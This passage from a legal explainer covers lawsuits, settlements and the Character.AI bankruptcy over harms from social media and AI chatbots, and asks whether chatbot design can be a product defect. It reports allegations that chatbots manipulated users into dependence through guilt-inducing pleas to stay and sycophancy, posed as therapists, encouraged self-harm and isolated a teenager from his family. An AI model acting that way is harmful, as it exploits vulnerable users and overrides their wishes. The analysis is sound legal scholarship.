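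The timing of appeals also affects how soon the law becomes clear. Federal defendants ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal, and in August the Ninth Circuit ruled on when a company can appeal over a Section 230 defence. Many companies that have to wait will settle rather than go through discovery and a trial, which gives the appeals court fewer chances to decide whether Section 230 covers addictive design.

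### The states' settlement with Meta

Gonzalez Rogers also heard the states' case. In June she refused to decide it for Meta without a trial, because the two sides disputed the facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began their trial on August 18.

The evidence was already embarrassing for Meta after a week. The states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide he had co-authored, with the words "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing it. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader, that internal studies found far more harmful experiences among young users than Meta admitted publicly. The states also accused Mosseri of promoting "Take a Break", a feature that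 nudged teenagers to close the app, although few used it.

Meta settled on August 26 without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the settlement the same day. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, though some reports counted 52. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

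Meta must pay about $12 billion over ten years. It will owe roughly $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, which could happen through settlements, legislation or verified voluntary compliance. The additional payments depend on what happens in each state, so a legislature that passes an equivalent law may bring its state more money. The guaranteed $1.2 billion a year is less than 1% of Meta's revenue, and the changes to the product may matter more than the money.

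Users under 18 will get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook by default, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. If the rivals adopt similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours by default, hide like counts and offer teenagers a feed that doesn't use their personal data to choose posts. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

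An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents will check the company's compliance and report to a committee of attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, but Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds.

The settlement still allows design features of the kind K.G.M. sued over. Meta can keep infinite scroll and leave autoplay on by default. The feed designed to maximise engagement also remains the default, though Meta will tell teenagers every 90 days that they can switch to a chronological one. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute said that very few users change such settings, and the evidence about "Take a Break" suggests the same.

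Meetali Jain, who directs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, objects that the settlement relies too heavily on parents. Gonzalez Rogers raised a similar concern in court about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts. Jain also points out that the settlement doesn't tell the auditor how to measure harm. Meta could comply with every time limit without its teenage users sleeping better or feeling less compelled to return. Cooper thinks the auditor's work plan could include measures of well-being, since the settlement doesn't forbid them. The public may see little of the results because the full audit reports are confidential, although JURIST reports that summaries will be public.

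Supporters of the settlement also have a good case. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that by asking a court to approve these protections, Meta has effectively conceded that law enforcers can regulate platform design. Meta would presumably dispute this, since a company can agree to terms that no court could have forced on it. Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that settlements involve compromise and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. The states also avoided years of appeals. The time limits apply unless a parent removes them, so teenagers don't have to opt in. A two-hour limit may do more for a compulsive user than removing autoplay would, although nobody has shown this yet.

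The settlement doesn't end the suits by individuals and school districts. But those plaintiffs can't sue Meta for breaking the settlement's terms, because only the participating governments can enforce them in court.

### From feeds to chatbots

Some of this applies directly to chatbots. A chatbot company can foresee that a teenager may use its product compulsively, and it can warn parents or limit her hours, as Meta now must. Meta's default limits would have cut Dana's four hours a night to two unless her father agreed to more. But the settlement doesn't bind her chatbot's maker, and the only rivals whose conduct triggers the extra payments are TikTok, YouTube and Snap. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers are "on notice" and won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. That is a reasonable prediction about pressure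 from officials, but it doesn't put developers under a legal duty.

Companies' internal records may matter as much in chatbot cases as they did in the social media lawsuits. K.G.M. won punitive damages partly because the jury thought the companies had knowingly disregarded children's safety. A chatbot maker that measured how long teenagers stayed, saw signs of dependence and kept the same design would face a similar accusation. R Street Institute concedes that a company that sells its chatbot as a source of emotional support would also find it harder to deny responsibility for foreseeable reliance.

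The distinction between design and content is much harder to apply to a chatbot. A feed arranges other people's posts, so Kuhl could tell jurors to ignore the posts and consider the scrolling. A chatbot writes the words itself, and those words can also be what keeps someone using it. When Dana says she ought to go to bed and the chatbot asks her another question, that question is both content and a design feature. Jurors therefore couldn't set aside the chatbot's words without ignoring most of what happened to her.

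The best experimental evidence about chatbots has the same problem. De Freitas and colleagues tested companions' pleas for users to stay by varying what the companion said, so their results are good evidence that the words affected behaviour. But those results don't fit a legal theory that treats the words as irrelevant.

Plaintiffs may have less need for the distinction here, because its main purpose was to avoid holding companies liable for other people's content, and no other user wrote the replies to Dana. The free-speech objection remains, and it may be stronger when the alleged defect is something the chatbot said. The R Street Institute points out that almost everything an AI system produces reflects some design decision, so a court that treats all those decisions as design alone could make a company liable for nearly anything its chatbot says.

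Dana's lawyers could avoid part of this difficulty by starting with features that have little to do with the chatbot's wording, such as the lack of a time limit, late-night notifications, or the failure to pause a very long session. These features most resemble infinite scroll. But they may explain less of her dependence than the chatbot's replies do, and the more of the harm her lawyers attribute to the replies, the less they can rely on K.G.M.

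## Who has sued chatbot makers, and how have the cases ended?

Bereaved families, users who say a chatbot drove them into psychosis, and ten American states have sued chatbot makers since October 2024. The families settled their suits against Character.AI, which has since filed for bankruptcy. The suits against OpenAI and Google are still pending. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of federal dockets and attorneys general's filings, reported on October 25 that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Almost all of the plaintiffs' claims about what chatbots did to people are therefore still allegations.

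### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that he had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots, including one that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and had become dependent on them. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents her, the chatbots drew him into sexual conversations, posed as a licensed therapist and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

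Garcia also alleged that her son withdrew to his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the company designed its chatbots to keep children engaged by "supplanting the actual human relationships" in their lives. A parent can testify to a child's withdrawal, but showing what the designers intended usually requires the company's own records.

The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied chatbots' goodbyes), Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), included claims for wrongful death, negligence and deceptive practices. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* also lists strict product liability and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Lawyers ordinarily plead several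 theories when, as here, nobody knows which ones a court will apply.

Garcia called Google a co-creator of the chatbot. Google had rehired both of Character.AI's founders two months before she sued, but it said it had never had a role in designing or managing the company's technology. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that one founder also tried to leave the case. He argued that a Florida court couldn't hear claims against him personally because he had never done business in the state. Garcia replied that he controlled Character.AI so thoroughly that the two were legally the same.

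Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed, treating the app as a product for some of them. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises that decision as resting on a cursory analysis.

The parties agreed to settle on January 7, 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit but gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or, with good cause, reopen the case. In February, an Orlando law firm was still claiming a share of the settlement, and the judge ordered it to prove it was owed anything. Moen dates the dismissal of the Character.AI settlements to October 2026. The dates probably differ because the January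 dismissal was conditional.

### The other Character.AI families

Two Texas families sued the same defendants on December 9, 2024, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). Both children were alive. The parents of one, a 17-year-old autistic boy, alleged that he stopped talking, hid in his room and began to harm himself after he started using the app. The other family alleged that the chatbots exposed their daughter, then 11, to sexual content for almost two years.

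Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes claims over a suicide, an attempted suicide and sexual content.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the Texas, Colorado and New York suits along with Garcia's, but didn't disclose the terms. Settling spared the families a trial about their children's private lives, but it left the law unchanged. For someone like Dana, the Texas suit was probably the most useful, because a court might have had to decide what a company owes a child who has withdrawn from her family but is still alive.

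In November 2025, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its changes "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'. If it works, a ban on open-ended chat addresses dependence more directly than a payment to a family does. But the attorneys general later complained that the ban applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors, that children could get around it, and that it did not cover a feature called Stories.

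### Why Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and who is buying it

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid.

Character.AI's finances were bad even apart from the lawsuits, so the suits alone may not explain its failure. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that computing made up 45% of its costs. Advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months but still covered less than a third of the monthly loss. The company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Legal bills and the loss of teenage users probably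 made its finances worse.

Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general sent the bankruptcy court a notice of the problems that any sale would have to address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the notice in detail. Several states had begun investigating after Garcia sued, and had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before it filed. The attorneys general wanted any buyer to check ages by more than a self-declared birthday, restrict minors' open-ended chats and remove characters that claim to be doctors or therapists. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale.

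User data became the main point of dispute. The company held conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. Many of those conversations concerned self-harm, eating disorders or sex. On November 14, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential.

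Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 23 to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains that the proposed contract wouldn't have required the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy, honour requests to delete data or refrain from reselling the chats. A similar coalition had objected separately to the Disney licence, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

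The states had a sympathetic case but a less certain legal position. They relied partly on Character.AI's privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny points out that bankruptcy law's special safeguard for personal data applies only if the company promised not to transfer it, and contends that Character.AI's policy allowed transfers. Other laws may still restrict the sale. For example, federal law requires a parent's verified consent before a company shares personal information about a child under 13.

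Smirks and Pangs won the auction on terms that gave the states part of what they wanted. Its bid included $24.7 million in cash, and it is owned by a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data, and that it wants to run the platform rather than sell the data.

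This exclusion will miss some children. The states say that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, so it probably recorded many minors as adults. The old chats of someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18 may also go to the new owner. The court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

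### What bankruptcy does to people with claims

If Dana's chatbot had been a Character.AI character and her family hadn't yet sued, they would ordinarily have to file a claim in the bankruptcy by a deadline. If they proved it, they would be unsecured creditors, meaning that no particular asset backed their claim. Secured lenders come first, then the costs of the bankruptcy and priority debts such as some wages. The remaining creditors usually share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. If $20 million were left for $100 million of claims, a family with a $1 million claim would receive $200,000.

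The deadline is a particular problem for claims about dependence. A company and its landlord both know about unpaid rent, but a user may take years to realize that a chatbot harmed her, and by then the money may be gone.

She would also struggle to recover it from the new owner, because the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The buyer would still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale, so a newly injured user could sue if the buyer ran the same characters with the same pleas to stay.

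A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits, but normally only those against the bankrupt company. A family could therefore continue its suit against Google or the founders if it could show they were legally responsible. Garcia's claim that Google co-created the chatbot looks more valuable in hindsight, because Google can pay a judgment that Character Technologies may not be able to.

The families who settled in January may be in a better position, depending on when the companies paid them. Anyone still waiting for Character Technologies' share is probably another creditor. A bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim payments made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, so even a family paid late in the summer might have to return the money.

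### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Like Dana, he had started using the chatbot for schoolwork. His parents alleged that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and helped him plan his death. Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* reports a further allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. If true, this was a severe case of the isolating replies that researchers have tested for, and it came from a product sold as a general-purpose assistant.

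OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court answer, the company said that he had broken its terms by using the chatbot without a parent's consent and by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point could also help his parents, because that many signs of a crisis would have given the company plenty of warning. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was at first "encouraged" by OpenAI's response after talking to its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

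On November 6, 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts. Four concerned suicides, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. Only one of the seven users was a minor. The lawyers alleged that people had started using ChatGPT for ordinary help with things like schoolwork or recipes, and that it had gradually become a manipulative confidant. They blamed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and said OpenAI had released it too quickly and designed it to be sycophantic.

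In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), Pierre counts at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025. They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. The actual number of suits was at least 13, with five against Character Technologies and eight against OpenAI. Adults, whom most child-safety rules don't protect, were more than half of the people in Pierre's count.

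California has coordinated many of these suits in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage shared questions, such as which internal documents about GPT-4o the company must hand over. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and has to prove a separate injury, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone. Separate claims make sense when one plaintiff is grieving for a son and another is recovering from psychosis.

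Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before they filed four more on October 14, 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of the four. Lawyers for Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, say he had no history of mental illness and allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works are recovering from what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

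The lawyers say that ChatGPT exploited its users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent, which seems to fit some of the cases better than others. Habib's father attributes his son's change of mind to "a few conversations" over three months, which sounds more like persuasion than compulsive use. A jury could hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT told Habib without deciding anything about dependence. The Hill and Works suits, which allege months of manipulation, bear more directly on dependence.

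The three suits include claims of manslaughter, negligence and product liability. Manslaughter is a crime, but these are civil suits, so the plaintiffs are seeking a remedy from the company and nobody faces prison as a result. Bernard and Hendrix report a fifth private suit from the same week, a proposed class action in federal court over how OpenAI acquired children's data.

### Suits over Google's Gemini

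Google has also been sued over its own chatbot, Gemini. In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who had died by suicide, alleged in federal court in California that Gemini had presented itself as his son's sentient wife and drawn him into a fatal delusion. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

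A North Carolina couple sued Google over their daughter's use of Gemini, which she began using through her school. The suit moved to federal court in California in November. The couple allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version on school-issued Chromebooks, and that it led their healthy 13-year-old into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Unlike Dana's father, who chose to let her have the app, a parent whose child uses a chatbot on a school laptop may have had no choice, so it would be harder for Google to blame the family for allowing it.

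Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) notes that while Google faced these allegations, it joined Meta and TikTok in suing to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction. Defeating that law wouldn't end the couple's suit, which is based on product liability and negligence.

### Why the states sue over deception

Before the states started suing, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies in an August 2025 letter to "err on the side of child safety" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). Companies that received the letter can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the risk to children.

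Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on January 8, 2026, alleging unfair and deceptive practices involving explicit and psychologically manipulative conversations with minors. No other state had sued the company by the time the company filed for bankruptcy. In October, Kentucky disclosed passages it had previously redacted. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes allegations that some of the chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves in 2025. Oberoi tried the platform in October and couldn't reproduce this behaviour, but the company had added safeguards by then, so the test is weak evidence about how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

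In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought a narrower action, alleging that one of Character.AI's characters had presented itself as a licensed doctor. The board doesn't need to show that the chatbot fostered dependence, though a user who believes it is a doctor may well rely on it more.

Nine states are suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight later suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on much the same facts.

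According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states argue that OpenAI's safety was a façade, citing its largely abandoned non-profit status, a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and app ratings of 12+ and 13+. The states' examples of harm include suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they raise dependence only as a supporting point.

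The emphasis on deception makes sense because deception is easier to prove. A state generally has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that matters to them. In Dana's case, that would be the website's statement that the app was safe for teenagers. The state could compare the statement with the company's own test results and ask whether a typical parent would have relied on it. It needn't prove that Dana was harmed, because such a suit is meant to protect the public from a misleading practice, which can be unlawful before anyone gets hurt. A private person suing under the same kind of statute usually has to show a loss.

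Evidence of injury still helps the state, because a series of hospital admissions would make the claim "safe for teenagers" look false. The company can answer that a word like "safe" is too vague to be a factual promise, or that it disclosed the risks elsewhere. If the state wins, the company may be able to comply by rewriting its website. Dana's father would benefit from knowing more, but the chatbot could keep asking Dana questions at bedtime.

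Consumer-protection law also bans unfair practices, even those that involve no false statement, and this ban fits dependence better than the ban on deception. Under the federal test, which many states follow or adapt, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A state could use this test against a company whose chatbot pleads with children to stay.

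The case would be difficult for the state. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has long said that emotional harm alone won't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the state would want evidence of lost schooling, medical costs or physical harm. The company would say that any user can close the app. The state would reply that a 15-year-old who has tried to stop and failed can't reasonably avoid the injury. The state would probably do better to challenge one feature than the whole product, because companions do relieve some people's loneliness, while it is hard to see how users benefit from a goodbye that makes them feel guilty.

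### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. A private plaintiff in a dependence case would most want answers to these questions, but usually has to wait until discovery to ask them.

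However, the Commission used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Such an inquiry usually produces a report and doesn't itself penalize companies or compensate injured users. In December 2020, the Commission ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it published its findings in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in the middle of 2029. The Commission can open an investigation or sue before then if the answers justify it, but it would still have to prove deception or unfairness.

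## Is a chatbot a product, and can its conversation be a defect?

American law has no settled answer to either question. The May 2025 order in *Garcia* treated Character.AI's app as a product for some claims, but no appeals court has reviewed the order. It is even less clear whether a chatbot's way of talking can be a defect. This second question matters more to someone like Dana, because most of what made her dependent happened in conversation.

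### Why the label matters

Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, applies only to products. If Dana's chatbot is a service, her family will ordinarily have to prove negligence, as they would against a tutor or an accountant. If an idea the chatbot put to her caused the harm, they may have no claim at all, since courts very rarely hold anyone liable for persuading a reader.

Calling the chatbot a product also affects whom the family can sue. Strict liability usually extends to every business that made or sold the product, so a shop can be liable for a heater that a factory designed badly, whereas negligence covers only those who were careless themselves. The two standards are closer in design cases, because judging a design often means weighing its risks against its benefits, roughly as a jury does in a negligence case.

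Product law developed around things people can touch. The second edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. The third edition defines a product as tangible property, but it also allows for other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Plaintiffs want software to fall under that exception. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the case cited is a 1984 dispute about taxing programs on punch cards, which is weak authority for a chatbot.

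Courts distinguish a book as a physical object from the ideas in it. A publisher could be strictly liable for a toxic binding, but not for bad advice in the text. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a strict liability claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and become so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. Other courts refused to extend strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons*, or to the ideas in video games and films that families blamed for a shooting. Dana's chatbot is somewhat like a chart when it balances a chemical equation, but much less so when it asks about her day.

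### The *Garcia* order, step by step

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to apply these rules to Character.AI. Florida has adopted strict liability, but the *Restatement* section it follows doesn't define "product", so Conway looked at how other courts had treated similar things. They generally agreed that ideas and words aren't products but had split over social media. In 2023, a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while Gonzalez Rogers, in the federal litigation, compared particular functions of the platforms to tangible property.

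In the most useful precedent, a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app was defective because it distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product for the purposes of this claim, because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea expressed in it.

Conway then sorted Garcia's allegations. Some were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others were about design, and she named four alleged defects:

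- The app didn't confirm users' ages.
- It had no mechanism for reporting problems.
- Users couldn't exclude indecent content.
- The company had programmed the characters to use human mannerisms.

She reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Garcia's son, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

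That reasoning favors plaintiffs. A working age check might have kept a 14-year-old out, so by this logic anything a character said to him resulted from the missing check. A publisher could object that the same reasoning would apply to books, since a dangerous chapter is "only possible" because someone printed it.

The mannerisms are the most interesting item for a claim about dependence. Garcia's examples included characters that stuttered to seem nervous or typed "Uhm". Although these are words on a screen, Conway treated them as design without explaining why. In her discussion of Google, she also accepted the language model's human-like character as an alleged defect. She did not say in either passage that warmth or flattery can be a defect, but plaintiffs can build on both.

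Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. The claims for strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment survived. Conway wrote that emotional distress claims of this kind typically require offensive physical contact, and that the conduct was aimed at the son and not at Garcia, who wasn't present. Dana could get around the last point by suing in her own name, but she still couldn't show physical contact by a chatbot.

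On negligence, Conway was not persuaded that the company had the kind of control over the boy that a hospital has over a patient. She relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk they can control has a duty to reduce that risk. The rule could cover dependence as well as suicide, if the company could foresee the dependence.

### What other courts have done since

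In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal the question immediately, and the settlement then ended the case. Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practice guide, says her order confirms that courts are extending the social media reasoning to AI. *The Listener's First Amendment* reads the order as treating the app as a product without holding that it is one. Conway wrote that the app "is a product", but with an important limit and before anyone had produced evidence. One trial judge's order at that stage is weak support for a trend.

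California matters most now because so many of the suits against OpenAI are there. The signs from its state courts aren't encouraging for strict liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the K.G.M. court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media, and argues that California should do so. That decision doesn't bind the judge handling the ChatGPT cases, and a chatbot's maker is less like a mere host of other people's conversations than Facebook is.

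The later rulings in chatbot cases have mostly been procedural. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is about whether to group the suits. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge doubted a parallel state case would resolve every issue. The suit includes a strict liability claim, but the judge didn't need to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

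In the Gavalas case, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). If a court agreed, plaintiffs could still sue over a missing age check, but they would lose most claims about what the chatbot does in conversation. After the *Garcia* order, Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins might offer plaintiffs "false hope".

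### When is a design defective?

Even if a court treats the chatbot as a product, Dana's family must still show that its design was defective. American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and states differ on which one applies.

Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Ayanian notes that Adam Raine's parents plead this test against OpenAI. The test suits products that people understand from experience. Ordinary people expect a parked car not to explode, but it's harder to say what they expect from two months of late-night conversation with software.

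The test may work better when a chatbot turns up somewhere unexpected. Few parents, for example, would expect a search engine to lead a child into heavy chatbot use. In the North Carolina suit over a school Chromebook, the girl's lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that she never sought out Gemini, which appeared one day in Google search. They allege that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

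Under the **risk-benefit test**, a jury weighs the danger of a design against its advantages. It considers how likely and serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In many states, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative existed. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

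Defence lawyers see the need to show an alternative design as an obstacle for plaintiffs, and Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) lists it with injury and causation among the limits on these suits. It is less of an obstacle when the claim concerns a chatbot's pleas to stay, because the Flourish app made none in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. If the claim concerned warmth, Dana's lawyers would have to say how much less warmth the company should have offered.

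A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The maker needn't warn of obvious risks, and the plaintiff must show that a warning would have changed the outcome. In Florida, a plaintiff who ignored the warnings provided, or already knew of the danger, loses. Conway let Garcia's claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks. Dana's father could allege the same. Dana's own claim is weaker, because a warning on day one might have meant little to her and by day sixty she knew she couldn't stop.

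Warnings can also protect the company. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Georgia court found in a 2025 defamation case that ChatGPT's disclaimers kept any reasonable reader from taking a false statement as fact, and that OpenAI's work on reducing errors showed it wasn't negligent. A chatbot maker could try the same defence with a notice about dependence, but it should be less convincing, because a reader who knows that a claim may be false can check it, while someone who knows that a habit is bad for her may continue anyway.

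### The negligence formula

If a court decides that a chatbot isn't a product, Dana's family still has negligence. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. On that account, a company owes a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Juries don't usually see the formula, and hardly anyone can fill in the numbers. But it does make clear what the two sides would argue about.

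Suppose a companion app has a million users and sends them pleading messages when they say goodbye. All the figures here are invented. Removing the messages would cost $300,000 a year in engineering and testing, or 30 cents per user. The messages give each user a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an injury that a court would recognise, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected loss (P × L) is therefore 50 cents per user, which is more than the cost of removing the messages, so the company should remove them. If the chance of injury were below about 1 in 167,000, the company could leave them in.

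The company would object that B is too low. If the pleas also bring in $1 million a year by keeping people on the app, counting that money raises B to $1.30 per user, and the company owes nothing. Whether B should include it is disputed. Some of the money comes from people who were happy to chat a little longer, and they would lose something too if the pleas stopped. But many people who stay after a plea still want to leave, and it would be odd to excuse the company because ignoring their wishes is profitable.

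The calculation changes for vulnerable users. Suppose that 8 of the 10 injuries expected each year fall on the 20,000 people who chat past midnight most nights. For them, P is 1 in 2,500 and P × L is $20. If switching off the pleas for this group alone costs $150,000, including lost revenue, B is $7.50 per user. Because B is less than P × L, the company would owe them this precaution even if it didn't owe it to everyone, provided it could identify them. It already has the timestamps it would need to do that.

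The real value of P is unknown, because the experiments on pleas didn't measure injuries. L is also uncertain, because it depends on which harms a court counts. If the court gives no weight to lost sleep and lost friends, only the rarer and more serious injuries count, and the formula may not require the company to do anything for Dana.

### Can warmth or flattery be a defect?

A missing age check is plainly a matter of design because nobody has to read a transcript to notice it. Memory, flattery and warmth are harder to classify because a user encounters them only in what the chatbot writes.

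Memory is probably the easiest of these features for a plaintiff to challenge, because the company built it deliberately and can switch it off. A researcher could give two groups of users the same chatbot, one with memory and one without, and compare how attached they became. This is close to the autoplay test, even though the remembered details appear in sentences.

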